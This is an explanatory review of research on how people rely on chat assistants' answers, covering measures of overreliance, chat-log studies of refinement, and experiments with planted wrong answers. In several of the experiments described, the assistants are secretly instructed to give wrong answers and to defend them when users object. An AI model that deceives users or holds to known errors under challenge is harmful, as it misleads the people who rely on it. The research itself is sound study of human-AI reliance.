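# Why people accept an AI assistant's first answer, and what back-and-forth does to the quality of the result

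## Reliance on an assistant's answer and how it is measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer written requests in fluent prose. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Their answers are often right, but a wrong answer usually reads just as well as a right one, so the user has to decide what to do with each reply. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study this decision, which they call reliance.

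A tenant asks an assistant for a short letter ending a lease, with the notice the lease requires. The assistant has no access to the lease and writes a polite, finished-looking letter that gives thirty days' notice. The tenant's copy of the lease requires sixty. The tenant can sign and post the letter as it is, check the lease, ask the assistant where the thirty days came from, type in the clause and request a new version, or correct the number by hand.

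A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. Use is single-shot if the tenant sends one request and then accepts or rejects the letter. Dialogue use means several turns on the same task, in which the user adds information, questions the reply or asks for changes. A user can also check an answer without dialogue, as when the tenant catches the mistake by reading the lease and discards the letter.

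Reliance means adopting the assistant's answer as one's own, whether it is right or wrong. Overreliance is adopting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes these two definitions as the traditional view. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, and people can have either without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of reliance.

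### Older ideas behind the research

Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, introduced the word "satisficing" in 1956, combining "satisfy" and "suffice". A person who satisfices goes through the options and takes the first one that seems good enough. Simon had in mind situations where nobody could work out the best option, so satisficing is often sensible. A chat assistant supplies a plausible option immediately, so the search can end after one option.

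Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 for numerical estimates, which tend to stay too close to the number people start from. Anchoring can also bias a person's check of an assistant's answer. For example, a tenant who has already read "thirty days" in the answer may read an unclear clause in the lease as thirty days too.

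In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to favour what an automated aid suggests and discount contrary information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. Much of the research on this bias concerns aircraft cockpits and intensive care units. Researchers distinguish errors of commission (following a wrong suggestion) from errors of omission (missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm). Overreliance on a chat assistant mostly leads to errors of commission.

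Cognitive offloading, a concept from Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, means using physical action to reduce the mental work of a task. *Offloading under cognitive load* gives the example of a driver who follows a navigation app, which frees attention for the traffic. Offloading often helps, and according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, external reminders can cut memory errors tenfold or more in experiments. Shaw and Nave's newer term, cognitive surrender, means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

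People can satisfice, or settle for a reply that seems good enough, and lose nothing if the reply is correct. They also lose nothing by offloading a task to an assistant that does it well. Overreliance involves accepting wrong answers, so a researcher has to know which answers were wrong to detect it.

### The two rates and a worked example

With an answer key, the rates are simple fractions:

- overreliance rate = wrong answers adopted ÷ wrong answers seen
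- underreliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ right answers seen

Say an assistant answers 100 multiple-choice questions and gets 80 right. For each question, a user either accepts the assistant's answer or picks another option.

| | Assistant right (80) | Assistant wrong (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User adopts | 76 | 15 |
| User rejects | 4 | 5 |

The user accepted 15 of the assistant's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 75%, and rejected 4 of its 80 right answers, an underreliance rate of 5%. Of the nine questions where the user rejected the assistant's answer, the user got four right. All four were questions the assistant got wrong, since rejecting a right answer means choosing a wrong one. Adding these four to the 76 right answers the user accepted gives the pair a score of 80, the same as the assistant alone.

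This can look odd, because the user accepted three quarters of the assistant's errors and the result is no worse than the assistant's own. But adopting a wrong answer just leaves the assistant's score where it was. The pair falls below the assistant only when the user rejects right answers, and rises above it only when the user repairs wrong ones. Write *p* for the assistant's accuracy, *o* and *u* for the overreliance and underreliance rates, and *c* for the share of rejected wrong answers that the user then gets right:

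score = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c*

The pair beats the assistant when (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *pu*. In the example both come to 0.04, so the two score the same. Without overreliance, the user would have rejected all 20 wrong answers and, repairing four in five as before, raised the score to 92. As assistants improve, users have less to gain and more to lose by rejecting answers. At 95% accuracy, a user who rejects one right answer in twenty loses 4.75 points per hundred questions, and a user who repairs every error gains only 5.

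The total share of answers adopted, 91 in 100 here, means little by itself. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) studies decisions with two options, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. Under that rule, the user above would score 81. In one example, the AI is right on seven of ten decisions. A person who adopts seven of the ten recommendations can end up anywhere from 40% to 100% correct, depending on which seven. The paper also shows that someone who can't tell good advice from bad would average 58% at that rate of adoption, and that such a person never does better on average than the AI alone.

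The standard definitions can lead to contradictory conclusions, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Suppose the user had rejected eight right answers instead of four. The pair would score 76, while following the assistant every time would have given 80, which suggests that the user relied on it too little. But 15 of the 24 errors are wrong answers that the user adopted, which suggests overreliance. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in published experiments, and it could lead a designer to fix the wrong thing.

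### What the person would have answered anyway

The 15 adopted errors may also include both cases where the user knew better but gave way and cases where the assistant confirmed a mistake the user would have made alone. Schemmer and colleagues regard it as the major disadvantage of the usual rates that they don't distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, they have people answer both before and after seeing the advice.

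Suppose the user in the example did this, and got 69 questions right before seeing any advice:

- On 60 questions the user and the assistant both started with the right answer.
- On 20 the assistant was right and the user was wrong. The user switched on 16.
- On 9 the user was right and the assistant was wrong. The user held firm on 4 and gave way on 5.
- On 10 both started with the same wrong answer, and on the last question they had different wrong answers.

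Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases where both start with the same answer and report two figures. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person changes to follow correct advice, here 16/20 or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice, here 4/9 or 44%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts as over-reliance only the five cases where the user gave up a right answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count those same five cases, but divide by every question on which the person and the AI at first disagreed. So the same behaviour yields very different numbers:

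| Measure | Count | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overreliance rate, as defined above | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Right first answers given up for wrong advice | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis | 5 of 30 | 17% |
| Disagreements in which the user sided with the assistant | 21 of 30 | 70% |

The last row is what Guo and colleagues call the reliance level. They compare it with that of an ideal chooser, who picks between the person's answer and the AI's as well as the available information allows. If the questions contain enough information to tell who is right, the ideal chooser scores 89 here and sides with the assistant in 20 or 21 of the 30 disagreements. The user sided with it in 21, so by this standard the user neither overrelies nor underrelies. The user's nine-point shortfall comes entirely from siding with the assistant on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call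 this discrimination loss and distinguish it from the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom.

Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent human answer before the AI comes in, and that people may anchor on their own first guess. A tenant who opens the chat window before thinking about the matter has no guess to anchor on, so these experiments may well understate how much such a person would rely on the reply. Even so, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind. Twenty of the studies relied on lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI.

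### Letters, code and long conversations

The tenant's letter has the right tone, the right layout and one wrong number. If the tenant corrects the number and keeps the rest, they have rejected the answer when reliance is measured by the whole letter, but accepted nearly all of it when reliance is measured by the sentence. The same difficulty arises with a program that runs correctly but contains a security hole. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard measures fail in such cases because they require one recommendation, a known right answer and a clear moment of decision.

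Reliance is harder to measure in a conversation because there is often no clear moment when the user accepts or rejects an answer. After four or five turns, the assistant's wording and framing have mixed with the user's own, and it is hard to tell which ideas came from whom. Some requests, such as whether to leave a job, have no right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance broadly enough to include inappropriately handing over a decision, but the share of wrong answers that users accept doesn't measure that.

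They propose several replacements:

- Edit distance, the amount of change between the assistant's text and the final one, along with similarity of meaning by sentence and by paragraph.
- Scores for how much each turn influences the next, including whether an early suggestion anchors later choices.
- Records of checking, such as opening a source or asking a follow-up question.
- Curves that plot how often people adopt answers against how often those answers are correct.

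Edit distance is probably the easiest of these to collect, but on its own it doesn't show whether the reader missed errors. A careful reader who finds nothing to fix scores zero, and so does a careless one who never looks. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by outcomes. On this definition, a person overrelies if they use the model and fail to reach their goal, and underrelies if they fail without the model but would have succeeded with it. This works where no answer key exists, though the outcome may take days or weeks to see. It also counts bad luck as overreliance, as when someone follows a model's sound career advice and then loses the job in a merger.

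Planting errors in the assistant's replies gets closest to the original rate. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants worked with a version of GPT-4 that inserted false details, 11 in a summary of a 700-word science article and 20 in suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen. The model had instructions to stand by the errors if challenged. Overreliance was measured as the share of planted errors that remained in the finished summary or itinerary. The weakness is the denominator, which includes errors that a participant never saw. A very short itinerary also contains few errors just because it leaves things out.

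Liu and colleagues also logged clicks, scrolling and pasting. In trip planning, heavy overreliers typically copied and pasted without editing five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for people who kept few errors. Software could watch for such signs while someone works, but a correlation in a sample this small doesn't show that they would reliably identify overreliance.

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and cover daily work that no experiment reproduces. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) asks software engineers whether they would be comfortable putting generated code into production without human review. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) uses a 20-item scale to distinguish, among other groups, students who check the output from students who hand over whole assignments. Both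 papers record self-reported habits and willingness. They cannot yield an overreliance rate because nobody knows how many of the answers behind those habits were wrong.

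## How often people take the first answer

Most research on how often people take an assistant's first reply records only whether they edited the reply or how many messages they sent, so it measures reliance rather than overreliance. The published figures also look inconsistent. In one experiment, two thirds of people said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited, while in one set of Anthropic's logs, six out of seven conversations include some refinement.

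### Press releases and law-school questions

The writing experiment dates from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, paid 444 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, to do two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it, while the other half signed up for an unrelated text editor. On the second task, 81% of the ChatGPT group chose to use it. The ChatGPT group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the other group, and graders from the same occupations gave its work 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.8.

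In the ChatGPT group, 68% said they had submitted the initial output without editing it. Noy and Zhang also saved a copy of each text every minute, and the copies are consistent with these self-reports. After a large block of text appeared, participants stayed active for only about 3 more minutes on average. But the group also reported that the share of its time spent editing had more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures unless many people counted reading the output as editing.

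Stopping early didn't lower participants' grades. The time they spent after pasting had no correlation with their grade, and the group's work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang had mixed in with the texts for grading. This was true even of participants who earned $1 per point and could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7. Sending the first output was a sensible choice for them, and a good example of satisficing without a visible loss.

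Editing may have improved the texts slightly without the experiment detecting it, because two graders' marks for the same text correlated at only 0.44. About 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT before, so they had no practice in getting a better second draft from it. Having a draft of their own may also have affected how participants used ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang gave some participants the chance to revise their text from the first task, which they had written before getting ChatGPT. Only 23% replaced it with ChatGPT's version, and another 25% used ChatGPT to edit it. In a later version of the paper, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang reported a time saving of 40%.

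In a study led by Aalto University in Finland and published in a journal in October 2025, ChatGPT got about a third of law-school admission questions wrong, as measured against an answer key. In the study's 2024 preprint, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave people 20 multiple-choice logic questions with a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside them and a button for copying the question. Participants with ChatGPT had to send at least one prompt per question and could send as many as they liked. The first experiment had 246 participants, all with ChatGPT, and the second had 245 with ChatGPT and 207 without.

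Most users rarely went beyond the one prompt per question that the study required, according to Aalto University's news article about it, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. When the first group described how they had used ChatGPT, 59% gave accounts that the researchers classed as high trust, meaning they pasted in the question and accepted the answer without further inquiry. Another 22% said they had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves.

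The preprint's log appears to conflict with "rarely more than once". It contains 11,944 prompts from 246 people who each answered 20 questions, or about 2.4 prompts per question. A minority of heavy users could have raised the average that far while the typical user sent one prompt per question, and some people probably pasted the question and the answer options separately. Fernandes and colleagues filtered out everything that looked like a copy of the question, which left 3,074 messages, including greetings, requests for clarification and questions about how sure ChatGPT was. So people wrote something of their own on at most 62% of the questions, and probably on far fewer, since they could send several messages about the same question.

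After the test, participants estimated how many questions they had got right:

| Out of 20 questions | Score | Own estimate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |

In the second experiment, people clearly overestimated their scores, by about as much with ChatGPT as without it. ChatGPT raised both the scores and the estimates. The first experiment, which borrowed its comparison group from an earlier study, found that people overestimated more with AI. The second is the fairer comparison because both groups worked under the same conditions, including the promise of extra pay for an accurate estimate.

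ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly above both groups that used it. If the answers participants received were as good as the ones ChatGPT gave alone, they lost slightly more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. Their confidence was not much help in choosing which answers to question, since in the first experiment it averaged 82 out of 100 on questions they got right and 77 on questions they got wrong. People who described ChatGPT as a partner scored about the same as the high-trust group (13.1 versus 13.0), though they believed they had scored 18.2.

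Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the correlation is small. Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI higher overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation. Self-rated skill at using AI in practice had almost no relation to overestimation. Some people may also just rate themselves highly on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their test results. Self-rated technical understanding had no relation to actual scores, and it didn't make people's estimates more accurate.

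### Refinement in Anthropic's logs

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. A classifier looked for eleven behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use. The most common by far, found in 85.7% of the conversations, was "iteration and refinement", meaning that the user built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response and moving on. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of conversations and checked facts in 8.7%.

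These numbers don't contradict the experiments, mainly because of how Anthropic chose the conversations. It included only those with several turns. Anyone who took the first reply and left was never in the sample, so the 85.7% can't tell us how often people do that. If a share *s* of all conversations ends after one turn, the share of all conversations with refinement is

0.857 × (1 − *s*)

With a quarter of conversations ending after one turn, that gives 64%. With half, it gives 43%.

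*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) sorted Claude conversations from February 2026, including short ones, into five types of interaction. Conversations in which people iterate on a task, learn something or get their work validated, which it groups as collaborative, together made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, according to the trade site PPC Land. The categories differ from those of the Index, so the comparison is rough, but refinement is evidently much less common when short conversations are included.

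"Refinement" is also a broad label. The tenant from the earlier example could ask for a friendlier tone, a shorter second paragraph, and then a more formal closing, and the conversation would count as iterative even though the letter still gave thirty days' notice. Judging by the Index, people often ask for changes but seldom ask whether the content is right.

The figures for questioning and checking probably understate how often people do either, because the chat log doesn't show a tenant reading the lease or a programmer running the code. This matters for the finding that has attracted the most interest, which concerns the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction and refined more in these conversations, but they questioned the reasoning less often (by 3.1 percentage points), checked facts less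 often (by 3.7) and pointed out missing context less often (by 5.2). Given the overall rates, this works out to fact-checking in about 5.5% of conversations with an artifact and 9% of the rest.

Anthropic suggests that polished output may look finished and so discourage questions, that accuracy may matter less for tasks like designing an interface, and that people may test the result elsewhere. The last explanation is quite plausible for code, since the obvious way to check code is to run it. It's less convincing for a report, because checking one usually means opening a source, and many users could just as easily ask Claude for a source.

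The Index also finds that users were 5.6 times as likely to question the assistant's reasoning in conversations with refinement as in those without. This is a correlation, and longer conversations give users more chances to do anything, including question the reasoning.

### How many conversations end after one turn

The value of *s* depends heavily on where the conversations come from. For years, researchers mostly used two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which gathered chats from websites offering free access to a model. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of one turn for both, so at least half of the conversations in each ended after the first reply. But many people only tried these sites out. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of the users in the larger release of WildChat had a single conversation there. In the same paper,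 ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people averaged about six turns per conversation, nearly twice as many as those of WildChat's heaviest users. Many of the donated conversations could still have had only one turn, because a few very long ones raise the average.

Yan and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations that people had shared by public link. The median was two turns, though people presumably share their more productive conversations. The average was 5.3 turns for ChatGPT, 4.9 for Gemini, 4.5 for Claude, 3.7 for Grok, and only 1.41 for Perplexity, which works more like a search engine. Perplexity's average means that at least 59% of its shared conversations had just one turn, since all the others had at least two.

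Two studies cover more specialised assistants. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) finds that 24.3% of 4,000 real customer-service conversations contained only one user message. *PersonaForge* (2026) examines 16,000 sessions, drawn from public datasets and a company's internal logs, in which people used AI agents to carry out tasks. Of these, 24.1% contained only one user message, and the median session contained ten.

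| Conversations | Share with one turn | Length in turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | at least 50% | median 1 |
| Publicly shared, all products | at most 50% | median 2, mean 4.6 |
| Publicly shared, Perplexity only | at least 59% | mean 1.4 |
| Customer service | 24% | median 3 |
| Task-performing agents | 24% | median 10 |

Not all of these users took the reply. Some of the customers who wrote one message probably gave up and phoned the company.

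The same task can also take one message or many, depending on the product. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report compares blog posts made in Claude's chat app or Cowork, a related product for longer tasks, with blog posts made in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The two groups of users are probably rather different, and an agent can do several steps of work before it responds, so its first answer may be closer to a finished draft. Still, counting turns to measure how closely people supervise an assistant will give very different results as work moves from chat to agents.

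In chat and Cowork, people took about 1.5 times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. *Learning curves* finds that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated more and were less inclined to hand over a whole task with one instruction. They may have learned to do this, or people who worked this way from the start may be more likely to keep using Claude.

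### What the later messages are for

A long conversation can consist entirely of accepted first answers. A participant in the Aalto study who pasted all 20 questions into one chat, one at a time, and copied out each answer would have produced a conversation of 20 turns. Measured by length, that conversation would count as deep engagement, even though the participant accepted the first answer to every question.

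In real multi-turn conversations from WildChat, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classes 40.4% of all user messages as new requests and 26.5% as repeat attempts at the same request with feedback. Without the opening messages, those shares are 55% and 36%. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), which uses different categories and a different set of conversations, finds that about three quarters of messages after the first extend or build on the previous task, and only 4% retry or revise it. Part of the difference must come from the labels, since a request for a related translation counts as new in the first paper and could well count as an extension in the second. *ThoughtTrace* takes the low number of second attempts as a sign that users rarely need to rephrase, but the number is equally consistent with users not noticing mistakes and building on them.

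In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for doubt directly by having a language model label the user's next message after each of 489,283 answers from WildChat and the shared conversations. Where the answer contained something to check and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of the next messages checked it ("Are you sure?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday"). This is much more doubt than the Index figures suggest, although Biswas and Lin also count proposing a specific alternative as a challenge.

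Their method leaves out every answer that got no reply, including all one-turn conversations and the final answer of every longer one, which is often the answer the user takes away. If each of the 98,007 conversations ended with a message from the assistant, users checked or challenged about 18% of all the answers. This figure shows how much the rate depends on which answers are counted, but it isn't a better estimate of how critical people are, because many of the other answers contained nothing to check.

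Doubt is also spread very unevenly. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five answers worth checking. In the most sceptical tenth, users checked or challenged about 70% or more of those answers. This group includes 14.0% of the conversations about technical help and 12.4% of those about information seeking, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Users probably challenge writing less because a press release that reads well usually gives them nothing definite to object to, unlike a failed command or a wrong date.

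## What people do when the first answer is wrong

Chat logs show when users doubt an answer, but rarely whether it was wrong, so researchers plant wrong answers and count how often people adopt them. In the largest of these experiments, people adopted most of the wrong answers they saw, and having the assistant made them more confident.

Planting errors also gets around a problem with natural ones. Assistants tend to fail on hard questions, and so do their users, so a high overreliance rate may only mean that people had no way to judge the answers. If an assistant is nearly always right, careless and sensible users will both follow it nearly always. A planted-error experiment separates following the assistant from the assistant being worth following:

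1. The researchers choose questions with known answers and prepare a plausible wrong answer to each.
2. For each participant and question, chance decides whether the assistant gives the right answer or the wrong one.
3. The participant reads the reply and submits an answer of their own.
4. Another group answers the same questions without an assistant.

Because chance decides which questions get wrong replies, those questions are on average no harder than the others. A participant who spotted every error would do no worse on them than people working alone. A participant who copied every reply would score 100% when the assistant was right and 0% when it was wrong.

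### Reasoning puzzles with a tempting mistake

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants worked on seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, and adding up the two prices exposes the mistake.

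Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window running GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants didn't have to use the chat, and they opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. The table gives the share of puzzles they solved, along with the results of Study 3:

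| | No AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

These averages include puzzles where participants didn't open the chat, so they understate the effect of reading a wrong answer. When participants in Study 1 consulted the assistant, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

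The second figure is larger than the harm the assistant caused, because the planted error was the answer that intuition suggests anyway, and people without AI also got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the chat window had no effect on puzzles where people left it closed, the whole 14-point loss comes from the 53% of puzzles where they opened it, a loss of about 27 points on those puzzles. So out of every 100 wrong replies, participants adopted 80, but they would have solved only about 27 of those 80 puzzles alone. In the other 53 or so cases, the assistant confirmed a mistake they would have made without it or replaced it with another.

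Confidence rose more than accuracy when participants used AI, unlike in the Aalto study, where nobody planted errors. Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 without AI and 77.0 with it. Accuracy rose only from 46% to roughly 51%, because the assistant was wrong about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong replies were not noticeably less confident.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

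Study 2 had 485 participants, about half of whom had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They all had the chat on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Hurried participants opened the chat with the assistant on 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without a time limit, and adopted 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%. But in the pooled data from all three studies, people under time pressure were worse at correcting the assistant. They replaced a wrong reply with the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than others.

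When the assistant was right, it also helped people who had a time limit. Those who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Those who used it at most once solved 34.0%.

In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants, all recruited online, earned 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The payment and feedback together more than doubled the share of wrong replies they rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also adopted slightly more of the right replies (92.2%, up from 87.6%), so they weren't just more suspicious of every reply.

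Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduce cognitive surrender without removing it. However, payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points when participants worked without AI and by only 15 when the AI's reply was wrong. A wrong reply therefore lowered accuracy, relative to working without AI, by about 19 points for motivated participants and about 12 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss. Motivated participants probably rejected more wrong replies mainly because they were working harder on all of the puzzles.

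Across the three studies, participants who consulted the assistant and got a wrong reply adopted it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. They gave the right answer 19.7% of the time, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive offloading, and a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time. These labels go beyond what the experiments measured. Surrender implies minimal scrutiny, but the experiments recorded only what people answered, not how closely they examined the reply. A participant who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at the wrong answer of ten cents and then saw that the assistant agreed would count as having surrendered.

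### Film questions and "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this the main outcome of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. No condition had correct advice, so the experiments measure the effect of mostly wrong advice compared with none.

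In Study 1a, which had 314 participants, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment as Study 1b, using stored replies from the same model. In Study 1b, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

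Study 2 added confidence ratings and put money at stake for half of the participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. In both conditions, people with AI got far fewer answers right than people working alone.

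Money made no clear difference to how often people declined in Study 2, perhaps because the instructions mentioned it only once. In Study 3, participants saw a reminder with every question:

| Study 3 | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, no money | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, money | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, money | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

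The first two rows show that the advice misled people even on some questions they would have got right without it. Wrong answers rose by 47 points, about 30 from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from questions they would have answered correctly.

Most participants with no money at stake seem to have copied nearly every reply they received. They asked for advice on more than five of the six questions. Two of the 18 stored replies matched the scoring key, so a person who requested and copied every reply would have scored about 11%, almost exactly what this group scored.

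With money at stake, participants with AI asked for advice less often (on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3), declined more questions and got more answers right. They still did much worse than people without AI, losing an average of 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with 3 cents. In Study 3, money raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller increase with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

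Bad advice was about as harmful when people hadn't requested it. In Study 4, the advice appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do above search results. Participants with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 7% right, compared with 35% and 27% for those who saw no advice. Putting money at stake raised the figures for those who saw advice to 7% declined and 14% right.

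People can reasonably say "I don't know" less often after reading a specific answer, because they have more to go on than before, and repeating the answer makes sense if the source is usually right. The fall in "I don't know" responses was harmful here because nearly all the advice was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right, though it would be surprising if they declined more often.

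### What people do with the mouse and keyboard

Liu and colleagues, whose assistant inserted false details, looked at what people did on screen as well as their final answers, because the answers alone don't show how people arrived at them. Besides the science summary and the Copenhagen trip, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the assistant and once without. The experts' ranking for the moon puts a box of matches last, but the assistant's planted ranking put it third. Participants' rankings were further from the experts' when they had the assistant than when they worked alone.

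Frequent copying and pasting was one of several patterns that accompanied overreliance. During the ranking task, heavy overreliers switched between the chat and the task three or four times in ten seconds, looking up one item at a time. People who adopted few errors read the reply first and then did several rankings in a row on their own. In the other two tasks, they often began by just reading the assignment. When editing the summary, they changed individual words, while heavy overreliers scrolled quickly and moved whole blocks of text.

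These patterns are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Liu and colleagues cut each session into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. They gave every window the overreliance score of the participant's whole task, so even a window of careful work got a high score if the participant overrelied on the assistant in the task as a whole. Only 18 of the 154 groups both passed the reliability checks and differed clearly in overreliance from the rest, and the researchers then interpreted those groups by hand. Only 60 to 70 participants per task had usable recordings. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so some of the copying may have been an attempt to finish in time. The instructions also told them to use the assistant and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take the work seriously.

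Nine heavy overreliers, and no other participants, stopped for a while during the ranking task and then typed a question to the assistant. Their questions were often good, including an objection that the moon has no air. One participant described discussing a disagreement with the assistant and reported that "it convinced me". These people had noticed that something might be wrong, but the assistant they asked had been instructed to defend the error.

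### Whether a second question could have exposed the error

None of these experiments gave participants a clear chance to discover the error by continuing the conversation. Liu and colleagues' assistant maintained its incorrect answers. In the film experiments, participants got one reply per question and could not respond to it.

Shaw and Nave's participants could chat with the assistant as much as they liked, and its behaviour was "unconstrained, except regarding the current CRT item", meaning the puzzle on the screen. Questions about that puzzle are the ones that matter here, but the main text doesn't explain how the assistant responded when someone asked it to check its arithmetic. Its hidden instructions may have made it repeat the planted answer, or it may have abandoned that answer. The analysis records whether people consulted the assistant, but not how many messages they sent.

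An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a particular mistake, so a follow-up question may work better in daily use than it did for the participant who objected about the moon. These overreliance rates therefore measure how people reacted to a wrong answer when further dialogue helped little or not at all. Shaw and Nave's participants could still have caught the errors by solving the puzzle themselves. People answering the film questions had only their memory to rely on unless they looked elsewhere, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether anyone did.

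### How far the results carry over to daily use

The assistants in these experiments were wrong far more often than current ones. Shaw and Nave's assistant gave the wrong answer on about half of the puzzles, and 16 of the 18 stored film replies were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but were often right on the others.

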